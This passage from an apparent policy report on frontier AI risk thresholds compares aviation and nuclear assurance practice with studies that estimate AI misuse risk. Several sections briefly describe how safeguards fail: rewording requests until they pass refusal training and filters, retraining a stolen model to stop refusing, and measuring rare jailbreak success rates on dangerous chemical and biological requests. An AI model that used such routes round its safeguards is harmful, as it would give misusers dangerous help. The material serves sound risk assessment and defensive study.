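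Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. Campos and colleagues later proposed a similar procedure, but theirs would require the company to stop. The more lenient version is easier to defend while estimates are this unreliable, but it weakens the argument about committing in advance, since a company could dismiss an inconvenient estimate as unreliable.

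### From a risk threshold to a test score

Koessler and colleagues derive a capability threshold in three steps:

1. Set the risk threshold.
2. Model the paths that lead from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold if the developer added no safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

The first step includes deciding what counts towards the limit. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter. For rocket launches, US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same as the previous total of 90.

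Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase. But it isn't clear what to measure the increase against. If each company assumes that its competitors will release equally dangerous models anyway, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk.

Here is an invented example. A regulator decides that a model may add no more than one chance in 1,000 per year of a cyberattack that blacks out a region and kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that five criminal groups a year would attempt this with the model's help, and that none could succeed without it. They also estimate that one successful break-in in 50 would lead to such a deadly blackout. If s is the chance that a group using the model breaks in, the yearly risk is about:

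5 × s × 1/50 = s ÷ 10

To keep this below one in 1,000, s can be no more than 1%.

The developer can't observe s in the real world, so it uses a set of hacking tasks instead. Suppose experts judge that a group would have a 0.1% chance of breaking in with a model that solves 40% of the tasks, a 1% chance with one that solves 60%, and a 10% chance with one that solves 80%. The capability threshold is then a score of 60%, and a model that scores higher needs safeguards. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the groups that get through can each have a 10% chance of breaking in, so the developer can release models that score up to 80%.

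The estimate of five groups a year is little more than a guess, so the table also shows what happens if it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The last column shows how many times teams using the model would have to attack a simulated network, without a single success, to show with 95% confidence that s is within the limit. These numbers come from the rule for failure-free testing.

| Groups that try each year | Highest acceptable s | Capability threshold | Failed attacks needed |
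|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 30 |
| 5 | 1% | 60% | 300 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 40% | 3,000 |

A model that scores 50% needs no safeguards if there are five groups, but is well over the threshold if there are 50. Because the inputs are multiplied, a tenfold error in the chance that a break-in becomes deadly would move the threshold just as far.

The capability threshold is therefore as uncertain as the risk estimate behind it, but it looks more precise. Someone who sees only the 60% figure can't tell that 40% or 80% might have been just as defensible, so a developer that uses this procedure should publish the estimates along with the score. The calculation still helps show which facts matter. In this case the developer most needs to know how many groups would try, and an intelligence agency is more likely to know that than an AI company.

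Aviation engineers set software levels by considering only how severe a failure would be, rather than deriving them this way. Koessler and colleagues criticise AI companies for something similar, saying they mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and neglect how likely it is to do so, which can make capability thresholds too strict. But going by severity alone, as aviation does, seems reasonable where nobody can estimate the likelihood to within a factor of ten. US nuclear regulation is a closer precedent for the derivation, since the regulator uses numerical safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

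### Rules that ignore probability

Some of aviation's safety rules apply no matter how unlikely a failure is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call such rules deterministic. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine deterministic rules with estimates of probability.

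Designers of nuclear plants must assume that a major coolant pipe breaks and that the worst single failure hits the safety systems at the same time, then show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the emergency cooling still protects the core. The design either passes or fails this deterministic test. Separately, analysts model thousands of possible accidents and estimate how often each would damage the core, release radioactive material and harm the public. This probabilistic work gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. Aviation also has deterministic rules, including a requirement that an aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off.

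The US Navy is stricter about probabilities. Its SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. The programme doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence, because nobody can verify them. It accepts only facts based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can check. Submarine engineers do use probabilities to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, but only to improve the design.

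Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI catastrophes would be so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require proof of safety against them. They acknowledge that nobody can provide such proof today. Nuclear engineers can list the accidents a reactor has to survive because they understand the physics. But a general-purpose model may have unexpected abilities or find ways around its rules, and nobody can test directly for a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore want more research into provably safe AI systems.

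However, the deterministic rules in their examples don't reduce any probability to zero. An aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still lose both. A similar rule for AI could require much less than proof.

Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe could apply to AI safeguards. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer relies on three safeguards: training the model to refuse, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and checks on who can open an account. The developer would have to assume that each safeguard in turn had failed completely, and show that the other two would still prevent the harm. Testers could check part of this by switching off the filter and trying to get dangerous help from the model, without having to estimate how often the filter fails.

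This rule would expose some weaknesses. If the same cleverly worded request can get past both the refusal training and the filter, the developer would have to count them as one safeguard, just as the FAA counts two pumps that share a power supply as one. Theft of the model would defeat the refusal training, the filter and the account checks together, because the thief could retrain the model not to refuse and run it without the other two. To satisfy the rule, the developer would need to ensure that no single security breach or dishonest employee could lead to a theft, or rely on obstacles outside its control, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

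The rule would also provide less protection for AI than it does in aviation. Two independent parts rarely break on the same flight, but an attacker who gets past one safeguard will go on to the next. Surviving a single failure would therefore be only a minimum requirement for AI, but an outsider could check whether a developer meets it.

### Inferring a probability from a standard

Another way to combine the approaches would be to let a developer claim a probability because it followed a standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "indirect" assessment. The standard would state what probability corresponds to each level of rigour, so a developer that met the standard wouldn't have to demonstrate the probability directly. A regulator could then set a limit on risk and enforce it by inspecting the developer's work.

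Barrett and colleagues cite DO-178C and ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, as examples of standards that set how much rigour each level of risk requires. But meeting DO-178C doesn't support a claim about probability, because its levels have no failure rates. IEC 61508 comes closer because it has bands of failure rates. To justify a number, a standards body would need to know how often systems built to the standard had failed in use.

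As Barrett and colleagues point out, frontier AI has no standard of this kind, so developers have to decide how much assurance is enough. Such a standard would be hard to write now. Developers haven't agreed on which practices make a model safe. A general-purpose model has no fixed function whose failure engineers could classify by severity. Companies also replace their models so often that any one of them is unlikely to build up a long service record. A committee could still write a standard that describes good practice, as DO-178 does, but it would have no basis for attaching a probability.

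Without a standard, a developer has to build its own safety case, and it is difficult to reach high confidence that way. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to be true. If doubts about the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubt that anyone could be so confident in judgements about future events. A complete case would have many more parts, and if it had 70, each would need about 99.93% confidence. Supporting the same claim with several different arguments might make that confidence easier to reach.

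### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators now have to deal with AI too. Manufacturers want to use neural networks in aircraft, but the line-by-line tracing in DO-178C doesn't work for these networks.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. They include supervised and unsupervised machine learning but leave generative AI for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). In September 2026, EASA still had to respond to public comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

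In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may supervise remotely or not be present.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FAA has also issued initial guidance in the United States. Much of the detail in both the United States and Europe may come from a joint standard that the engineering organisation SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, described it as guidance on the development process and said the committee hoped regulators would accept it as a way to comply with their rules. The standard's first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before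 they enter service.

The joint committee began work in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December and supporting reports due in June 2027. Aviation has experienced regulators and decades of practice with certified software, yet it has spent seven years drafting a standard for a narrow kind of machine learning. A comparable standard for frontier AI could easily take longer.

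Engineers have shown that some machine learning systems can meet existing assurance requirements, but only up to Level C. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a way to go beyond Level C for a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. A table lists the correct advice for each situation, but even a heavily reduced version needs more than two gigabytes, and a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A small neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space.

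Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of the system. Their best networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of the entries in the full table. They compared each network with that table and built a smaller correction table containing the right advice for every entry the network got wrong. Together, the network and correction table form what they call a safety net, which gives the right advice for every entry, so there is no error rate left to estimate for those situations. This works because the full table provides a correct answer for every case and is small enough to check completely, but nobody has such a table for a chatbot.

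### A failure budget for a neural network

Where engineers can't check every input, they may be able to give a neural network part of the aircraft system's failure budget. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example adapted from an earlier case study. A neural network recognises no-entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn the crew. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai then allows for other causes and for the number of signs on an average flight, which leaves the sign detector a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

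The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network recognises it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network has a 10% chance of missing the sign in each image, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. It would reach the full budget at a miss rate of 12.4%.

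Pai therefore requires a miss rate of no more than 10% per image, which turns a limit on a failure of the aircraft system into an error rate that testers can measure. They need about 26,400 independent images to be 99.9% confident that the measurement error is within half the gap between 10% and 12.4%.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Pai accepts that it doesn't hold for 12 very similar images of the same sign in the same fog. He uses it only to set the requirement and says engineers must verify the detector on realistic sequences. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. Testing complete approaches avoids the problem. About 15,000 representative approaches without a missed sign would show, with 95% confidence, that the detector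 is within its budget.

### Why this works for a sign detector but not a chatbot

A neural network will give some wrong answers even if its developers follow their process perfectly, because it has to generalise from a limited set of examples. Engineers therefore need to know how often it will be wrong. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical budget for learned components.

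In principle, the error rate of a neural network is no different from the failure rate of an ordinary program. For the sign detector, it is practical to measure because:

- the budget is fairly loose;
- testers know the right answer for every image;
- engineers can describe the conditions in which the aircraft will use the detector;
- the network's answer depends only on the current image;
- nobody is trying to make it miss a sign.

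If missing a sign were catastrophic, the limit would be around one in a billion and the tests would again be far too long.

A general-purpose model used by the public doesn't meet these conditions. Its developer can't describe in advance everything people will ask. The right answer may depend on who is asking, since the same explanation could help a student or a terrorist. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, and some users deliberately look for failures. A developer can measure how often a model answers a fixed set of dangerous questions, but to turn that rate into a yearly chance of catastrophe, it must also estimate how many attackers there are and what they could achieve. Those estimates were the weakest inputs in the blackout example.

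Some parts of an AI system are more like the sign detector. A filter has a single task, and experts can label many requests as dangerous or harmless, so a regulator could give it an error budget. In the blackout example, the regulator might allow the filter to let through one group in ten. But unlike the sign detector, a filter faces attackers, who can keep rewording a request until it gets through. The measured error rate would apply only to the kinds of attack in the test, and testers would have to measure it again as people invented new ones.

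## Can the risks of frontier AI be estimated well enough to enforce a number?

Critics of numerical limits doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how many attackers there are or how much harm they could do. Supporters think experts can make estimates good enough to act on, or will learn to. Several research teams have now tried, using methods that differ mainly in how much they rely on expert judgement rather than measurement.

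### Estimates built on expert judgement

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing missile designs. The team includes Campos and Papadatos, who want developers to set risk thresholds. In each model, the expected damage per year is a product of four factors:

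attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, because the attacker has to complete them all.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and one expert reviewed each model. This baseline is the best-measured part of the work, but the data are poor. Attackers rarely reveal their failures, victims often hide attacks, and sources give very different values for the same statistic.

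Next, Murray and colleagues estimated how AI changes each factor. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Researchers can measure which of these tasks a model solves, but no data connect success on them to real crime. Experts therefore had to estimate the connection by answering questions such as how many groups would attempt an attack if an AI system could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

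The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people holds a small company's data to ransom. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every factor at every level of AI ability, about 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This process took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

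In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The language model thought AI tools might get in the attackers' way, but part of the fall came from how it expressed its uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers calculated the average from the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value:

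average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attackers, with a range from 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If the language model's best guess with AI is 12, with a range from 8 to 16, the average is 12. The best guess has gone up, but the estimated risk has almost halved because the range is narrower.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After all the factors were multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase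 in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

Moderate disagreements about each factor become large when the factors are multiplied. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the product would still typically be wrong by a factor of about nine.

A regulator would also have to decide which number to compare with the limit. The human experts' distribution had such a long tail of high values that more than three quarters of the simulated values were below the average. A model could therefore pass if the law used the median and fail if it used the average.

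Even a perfect estimate of average damage cannot show whether some risk thresholds have been crossed. Campos and colleagues' example threshold was a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, which depends on how likely extreme losses are. Murray and colleagues did not model extreme losses separately. They also assumed that attackers can get past all of a model's safeguards and left out most of what defenders might do in response, which probably makes their estimates too high, but they could not include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point, since specific numbers help experts identify where they disagree.

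### Bands instead of exact figures

A less precise estimate may be easier to defend. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. Engineers can divide a power plant into pumps, valves and switches with known failure rates. They can't divide a neural network this way, so Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessors write out how it might lead to harm and break the path into steps:

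P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Assessors can use measurements to help estimate some of them. For example, if testers got past a filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how often attackers would. For steps that involve society's response, assessors mostly rely on structured judgement.

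The assessors then choose a likelihood band, which usually spans a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels, which range from at least one death to more than 500 million deaths. If assessors on a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and estimate again, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems justified. A spreadsheet converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

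These levels are too coarse for many legal limits. For the most severe harms, each level covers a hundredfold range, so chances of one in 15,000 and one in 900,000 both score 7. The likelihood bands are finer, but none contains aviation's figure of one in a billion. The second-lowest band goes down to one in 100 million, and the lowest covers only chances of one in a trillion or less.

The overall score is also the highest risk level of any scenario, not a total, so a system with fifty dangerous scenarios could get the same score as a system with one. A regulator using the spreadsheet to enforce a limit on total risk would have to divide that limit among an assumed number of scenarios, as the British authority did for Concorde, or find a way to add up the risks of overlapping scenarios.

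Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may reach different results, and that estimates are hard to validate for rare or unprecedented events. They argue that precision often matters less than it seems. If a catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions of people, even a probability far below 1% implies a large expected loss, so rough bands are enough to show that the danger deserves attention. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model exceeds a regulator's limit.

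### Forecasting failures from near misses

Some inputs to a risk estimate don't need expert judgement. For example, a developer can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, although the worst failures may be too rare to appear in testing. The rule for failure-free testing treats every safe answer alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring how close each request came to producing a harmful answer.

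A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses today might succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure this chance for each test request. They then look at how the chance rises among the most dangerous requests and extend the trend to a larger number of requests. If p is the chance that a request produces the harmful answer, they convert it to a score:

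score = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that the most dangerous request in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of working (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in a thousand has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests:

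| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the most dangerous request works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer that tested only a thousand requests would probably see no failure, but could still predict that someone making 100,000 requests would find one that causes a failure fairly often.

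Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how dangerous the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same predictions as the 72%, those off by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of at least 3,000.

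Levy and Perl's test also extends a curve beyond the data, but Jones and colleagues checked their own forecasts against tens of thousands of further requests. That makes theirs the best-checked estimate here, though it covers only one step on the way to harm. In most experiments, they looked for a particular sentence or keyword instead of judging whether the whole answer would help someone. They also assumed that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't learn from refusals. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while a popular model receives billions a day.

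A measurement like this could supply the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which Murray and colleagues left out. It would not help estimate the number of attackers or the damage they do.

### The cost of measuring one input

An important input to estimates of biological risk is how much AI improves a novice's chance of completing difficult laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block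 dangerous biology questions.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Full attendance would have taken:

153 × 39 × 4 ≈ 23,900 hours

That is about twelve years of full-time work, not counting the staff, the laboratory or the analysis.

The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results were compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6 (95% confidence interval), a more than tenfold range for one input to a risk estimate. The trial would have needed roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

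Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI reached almost every intermediate step more often than people without it, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

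A cheaper, computer-based test might have been misleading. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks and participants were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a risk model that used the computer result instead of the laboratory one would start from a much larger estimate of AI's effect.

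Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, newer models had come out, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn. The result could change with newer models. Participants struggled with one task partly because the tested models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

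A legal limit based on laboratory trials would therefore either delay each release for months or rely on a measurement of an older model. Regulators could instead use quick tests most of the time and run occasional trials to check how well those tests predict laboratory results. They still wouldn't know how well the tests worked for a new model that had improved in a way the last trial hadn't covered.

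Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. Once models solve every task, the benchmark can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, and experts have to make new estimates of the effect of harder tasks.

### Added risk depends on the comparison

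Where AI adds to an existing danger, developers often estimate only the marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in a baseline situation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use very different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

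Suppose that a certain kind of attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 without AI, and that successive models have raised it. A developer now releases a model that brings it to 3 in 10,000:

| Baseline | Risk before, per 10,000 | Risk after, per 10,000 | Added risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The developer's previous model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A competitor's current model | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

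The model is equally dangerous in every row, but the largest estimate of added risk is 20 times the smallest. If the law allowed a model to add a risk of 0.5 in 10,000, this one would be illegal under the first two baselines and legal under the third. Two developers could also report the same added risk even though one model was much more dangerous than the other.

A moving baseline also hides gradual increases. If each of five models in a row raises the risk by 20%, each change looks small, but the risk ends up about 2.5 times as high. European transport regulators use a comparable rule, under which a new system may be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Applied strictly, that rule stops the risk from rising, whereas a rule that permits a small increase over the latest model does not.

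The studies above also use different baselines. Murray and colleagues compared AI with a world in which it gave attackers no useful help, while Hong and colleagues compared it with the internet of 2025. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Nobody could combine these estimates without first converting them to a common baseline. A regulator could set one baseline date for everyone, or limit total risk instead of the increase over a baseline. Choosing a baseline doesn't require scientific progress, so regulators could solve this part of the problem now.

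### What an estimate is good enough for

Whether these estimates are good enough depends on how people use them. An estimate could help a developer rank risks, it could trigger a closer review, or it could determine whether releasing a model is legal.

Ranking risks is the least demanding use of the estimates, because an error that affects two risks equally doesn't change their order. If analysts overestimate the number of criminals by the same factor in two scenarios, they will still put the worse one first. Murray and colleagues think their models are useful for setting priorities this way. Since the human experts and the language model could differ by more than a factor of ten, small differences between scenarios mean little. Large differences deserve more weight if the same people estimated both scenarios with the same method.

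Requiring a review can also work when estimates have large errors, since a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. If a regulator is worried by a risk of one in 10,000 per year and thinks estimates may be ten times too low, it could require a review at one in 100,000. It could also require one whenever a developer's estimate rises sharply from one model to the next, which would work even if every estimate had the same bias. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that major updates and newly discovered weaknesses should also prompt reassessment. Existing methods are good enough for deciding when to require a review, as long as nobody treats a low estimate as proof of safety.

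Deciding legality is much harder. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 per year and everyone knows that estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten. An estimate of one in 100 would mean the true risk is over the limit, and one in a million would mean it is under. But the regulator couldn't decide any case between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 unless it put the burden of proof on the developer.

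Russell could reply that today's risks are far above his limit, since the company heads' figures would have to be about 100,000 times too high for AI to meet it. An error that large would be absurd in an ordinary measurement, but nobody knows how large the errors are in personal guesses about an event that has never happened. Agreement among experts doesn't show that the errors are small, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the experts might all be far from the truth.

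A developer also has a stronger reason to distort a risk estimate when the estimate determines whether its product is legal. The developer could then lose the product by admitting to a high risk, whereas it would lose little if the admission only led to more tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to express a risk either as a probability or with a word such as "moderate", according to Ziosi and colleagues. The code also calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty, which developers often fail to include. It is difficult to set a margin without knowing how wrong the estimates tend to be. Most of the estimates above come from experts. The evidence supports using expert estimates to rank risks that differ greatly and to trigger reviews, but not yet to make a release illegal.

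### How to find out whether the estimates are any good

Forecasters can improve that evidence by recording their predictions and comparing them with what happens. Ransomware and invoice fraud are common, so a team could predict next year's attacks and losses and learn within about a year how accurate it was. For less common events, it could check predictions in groups. If a team gives each of 200 unrelated events a 1% chance, about two should happen. If ten happen, the team is almost certainly underestimating the risks.

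Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest hindcasting, where forecasters use only information available at some past date to predict what happened next. This produces results immediately, but the forecasters must not already know the answer. A language model used as the expert would need training data that ended before the events.

Scoring requires good records of what happened. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. Even a complete count of cyberattacks wouldn't show how many of the attackers used AI, or whether they would have succeeded without it.

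Several teams could also estimate the same risk without seeing each other's work. Murray and colleagues worry that their reviewers stayed too close to the finished models they were given, and suggest having experts build their own models before seeking consensus. Estimates of one in 1,000 and one in a million from two teams with the same evidence and baseline would be useless for enforcement. But if the teams repeatedly came within a factor of two or three of each other, a developer would find it harder to dismiss the result as one group's opinion.

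But agreement between teams can mislead. Risk analysts who read the same reports or ask the same language model may make the same mistakes, like the programmers whose separate versions failed together. Agreement is much better evidence when the teams' earlier forecasts have also been accurate.

Within a few years, this kind of record could justify enforcing a limit on frequent harms such as fraud. For a global catastrophe, forecasters could test only their predictions about the early steps, such as how often attackers get past a filter or how many groups try to obtain a pathogen. Accurate predictions of those steps would be a reason to take the forecasters more seriously, but their estimates of the later steps would still be untested judgements.

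## Does following an assurance process make systems safer?

A regulator that can't yet enforce a limit on the probability of a catastrophe can still tell companies what development process to follow, as aviation regulators do with software. Such rules are worth having only if they make the product safer. Supporters of assurance levels point to aviation's safety record, and critics reply that nobody has shown what the levels contributed to it. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft, because aviation has used DO-178B and its successor for more than thirty years, while the first AI frameworks date from 2023.

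### The record in service

Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no loss of an aircraft carrying passengers that had been attributed to software failure. Rushby found the same three years earlier and added that software has prevented many accidents. Disoriented crews used to fly working aircraft into the ground or mountains, and these accidents caused half of all aviation deaths. Warning systems that depend on software have largely ended them.

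A rough calculation shows how strong this record was. If 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate about a billion hours in 15 years. If software caused no crashes in that time, the rule for failure-free testing would give 95% confidence that the rate of such crashes is below three per billion hours. The FAA's method would allow a much higher rate, since a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, add up to a hundred crashes per billion hours. But the calculation treats every jet as the same product. Some had little software, or software older than DO-178B, and an average over the whole fleet is weak evidence about any one program.

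A count of crashes also leaves out the failures that pilots handled safely. In 2005, a fault in the unit that supplies air and motion data disrupted the flight of a Boeing 777 off Western Australia. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels suspects that aviation has relied on automation less than people think, and sees growing evidence that crews are getting worse at coping when it fails.

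Rushby tried to allow for such events. By 2011, software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. That software had flown far less than a billion hours, so Rushby put the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps one failure per ten million hours, or worse.

### What a level might be worth

Rushby uses this estimate to tackle the puzzle of why more evidence of correctness should make software suitable for a job that demands fewer failures. The proposed answer, which builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that a higher level gives a better chance that the software is perfect. Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. The chance of failure then has two parts:

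P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has flaws, and they typically want enough testing to show that the chance of those flaws causing a failure is below one in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that flawed software will fail, so the chance of failure equals the chance that the software is flawed. On that assumption, if the absence of crashes proved a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance that a Level A program had a dangerous flaw would have to be only one in a billion.

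Rushby doesn't believe that Level A is this good. Manufacturers also test the software extensively as part of the complete aircraft, although they take no credit for this under DO-178B. Suppose that this testing keeps the second part below one in 1,000, and that the overall failure rate is one in ten million:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

Level A would then leave about one chance in 10,000 that a program is flawed. This estimate is rough, because both inputs are guesses and it ignores the difference between a failure per hour and a failure per use. But it shows that tests of the whole aircraft could account for a large part of the record.

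### Other explanations for the record

Rushby thinks the requirements in DO-178B are probably sound, but suspects that other factors also contribute to aviation's safety record. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and later rules reflect what they learn. Aircraft designs change slowly, in generations 10 or 20 years apart. Few companies build aircraft systems, most of them have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers. If these factors do help, the record could get worse as manufacturers outsource software to companies without a tradition of safety, even if those companies meet every objective in DO-178B.

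Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports on a 2014 workshop about how to test safety standards. It points out that careful developers may both follow a standard and build safe systems, without the standard being what makes the systems safe. Several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

A standard might still be useful in other ways. It could teach newcomers good practice, or keep out companies that aren't competent enough to comply. It could also give certifiers leverage, because a company that needs their approval may agree to a safer design. Graydon and Holloway found no widely agreed definition of what it means for a standard to work. A study that tested only one of these effects could miss the others.

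### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

In 2012, NASA agreed with the FAA to work out why following DO-178C should produce safe software. The standard lists what a developer must achieve but mostly doesn't explain why. In the Explicate '78 project, Holloway and Graydon rewrote the standard as an argument, with conclusions, premises, and reasons why the premises are enough to support the conclusions. They used its own words where they could, avoided guessing at missing reasons, and finished the argument before judging it.

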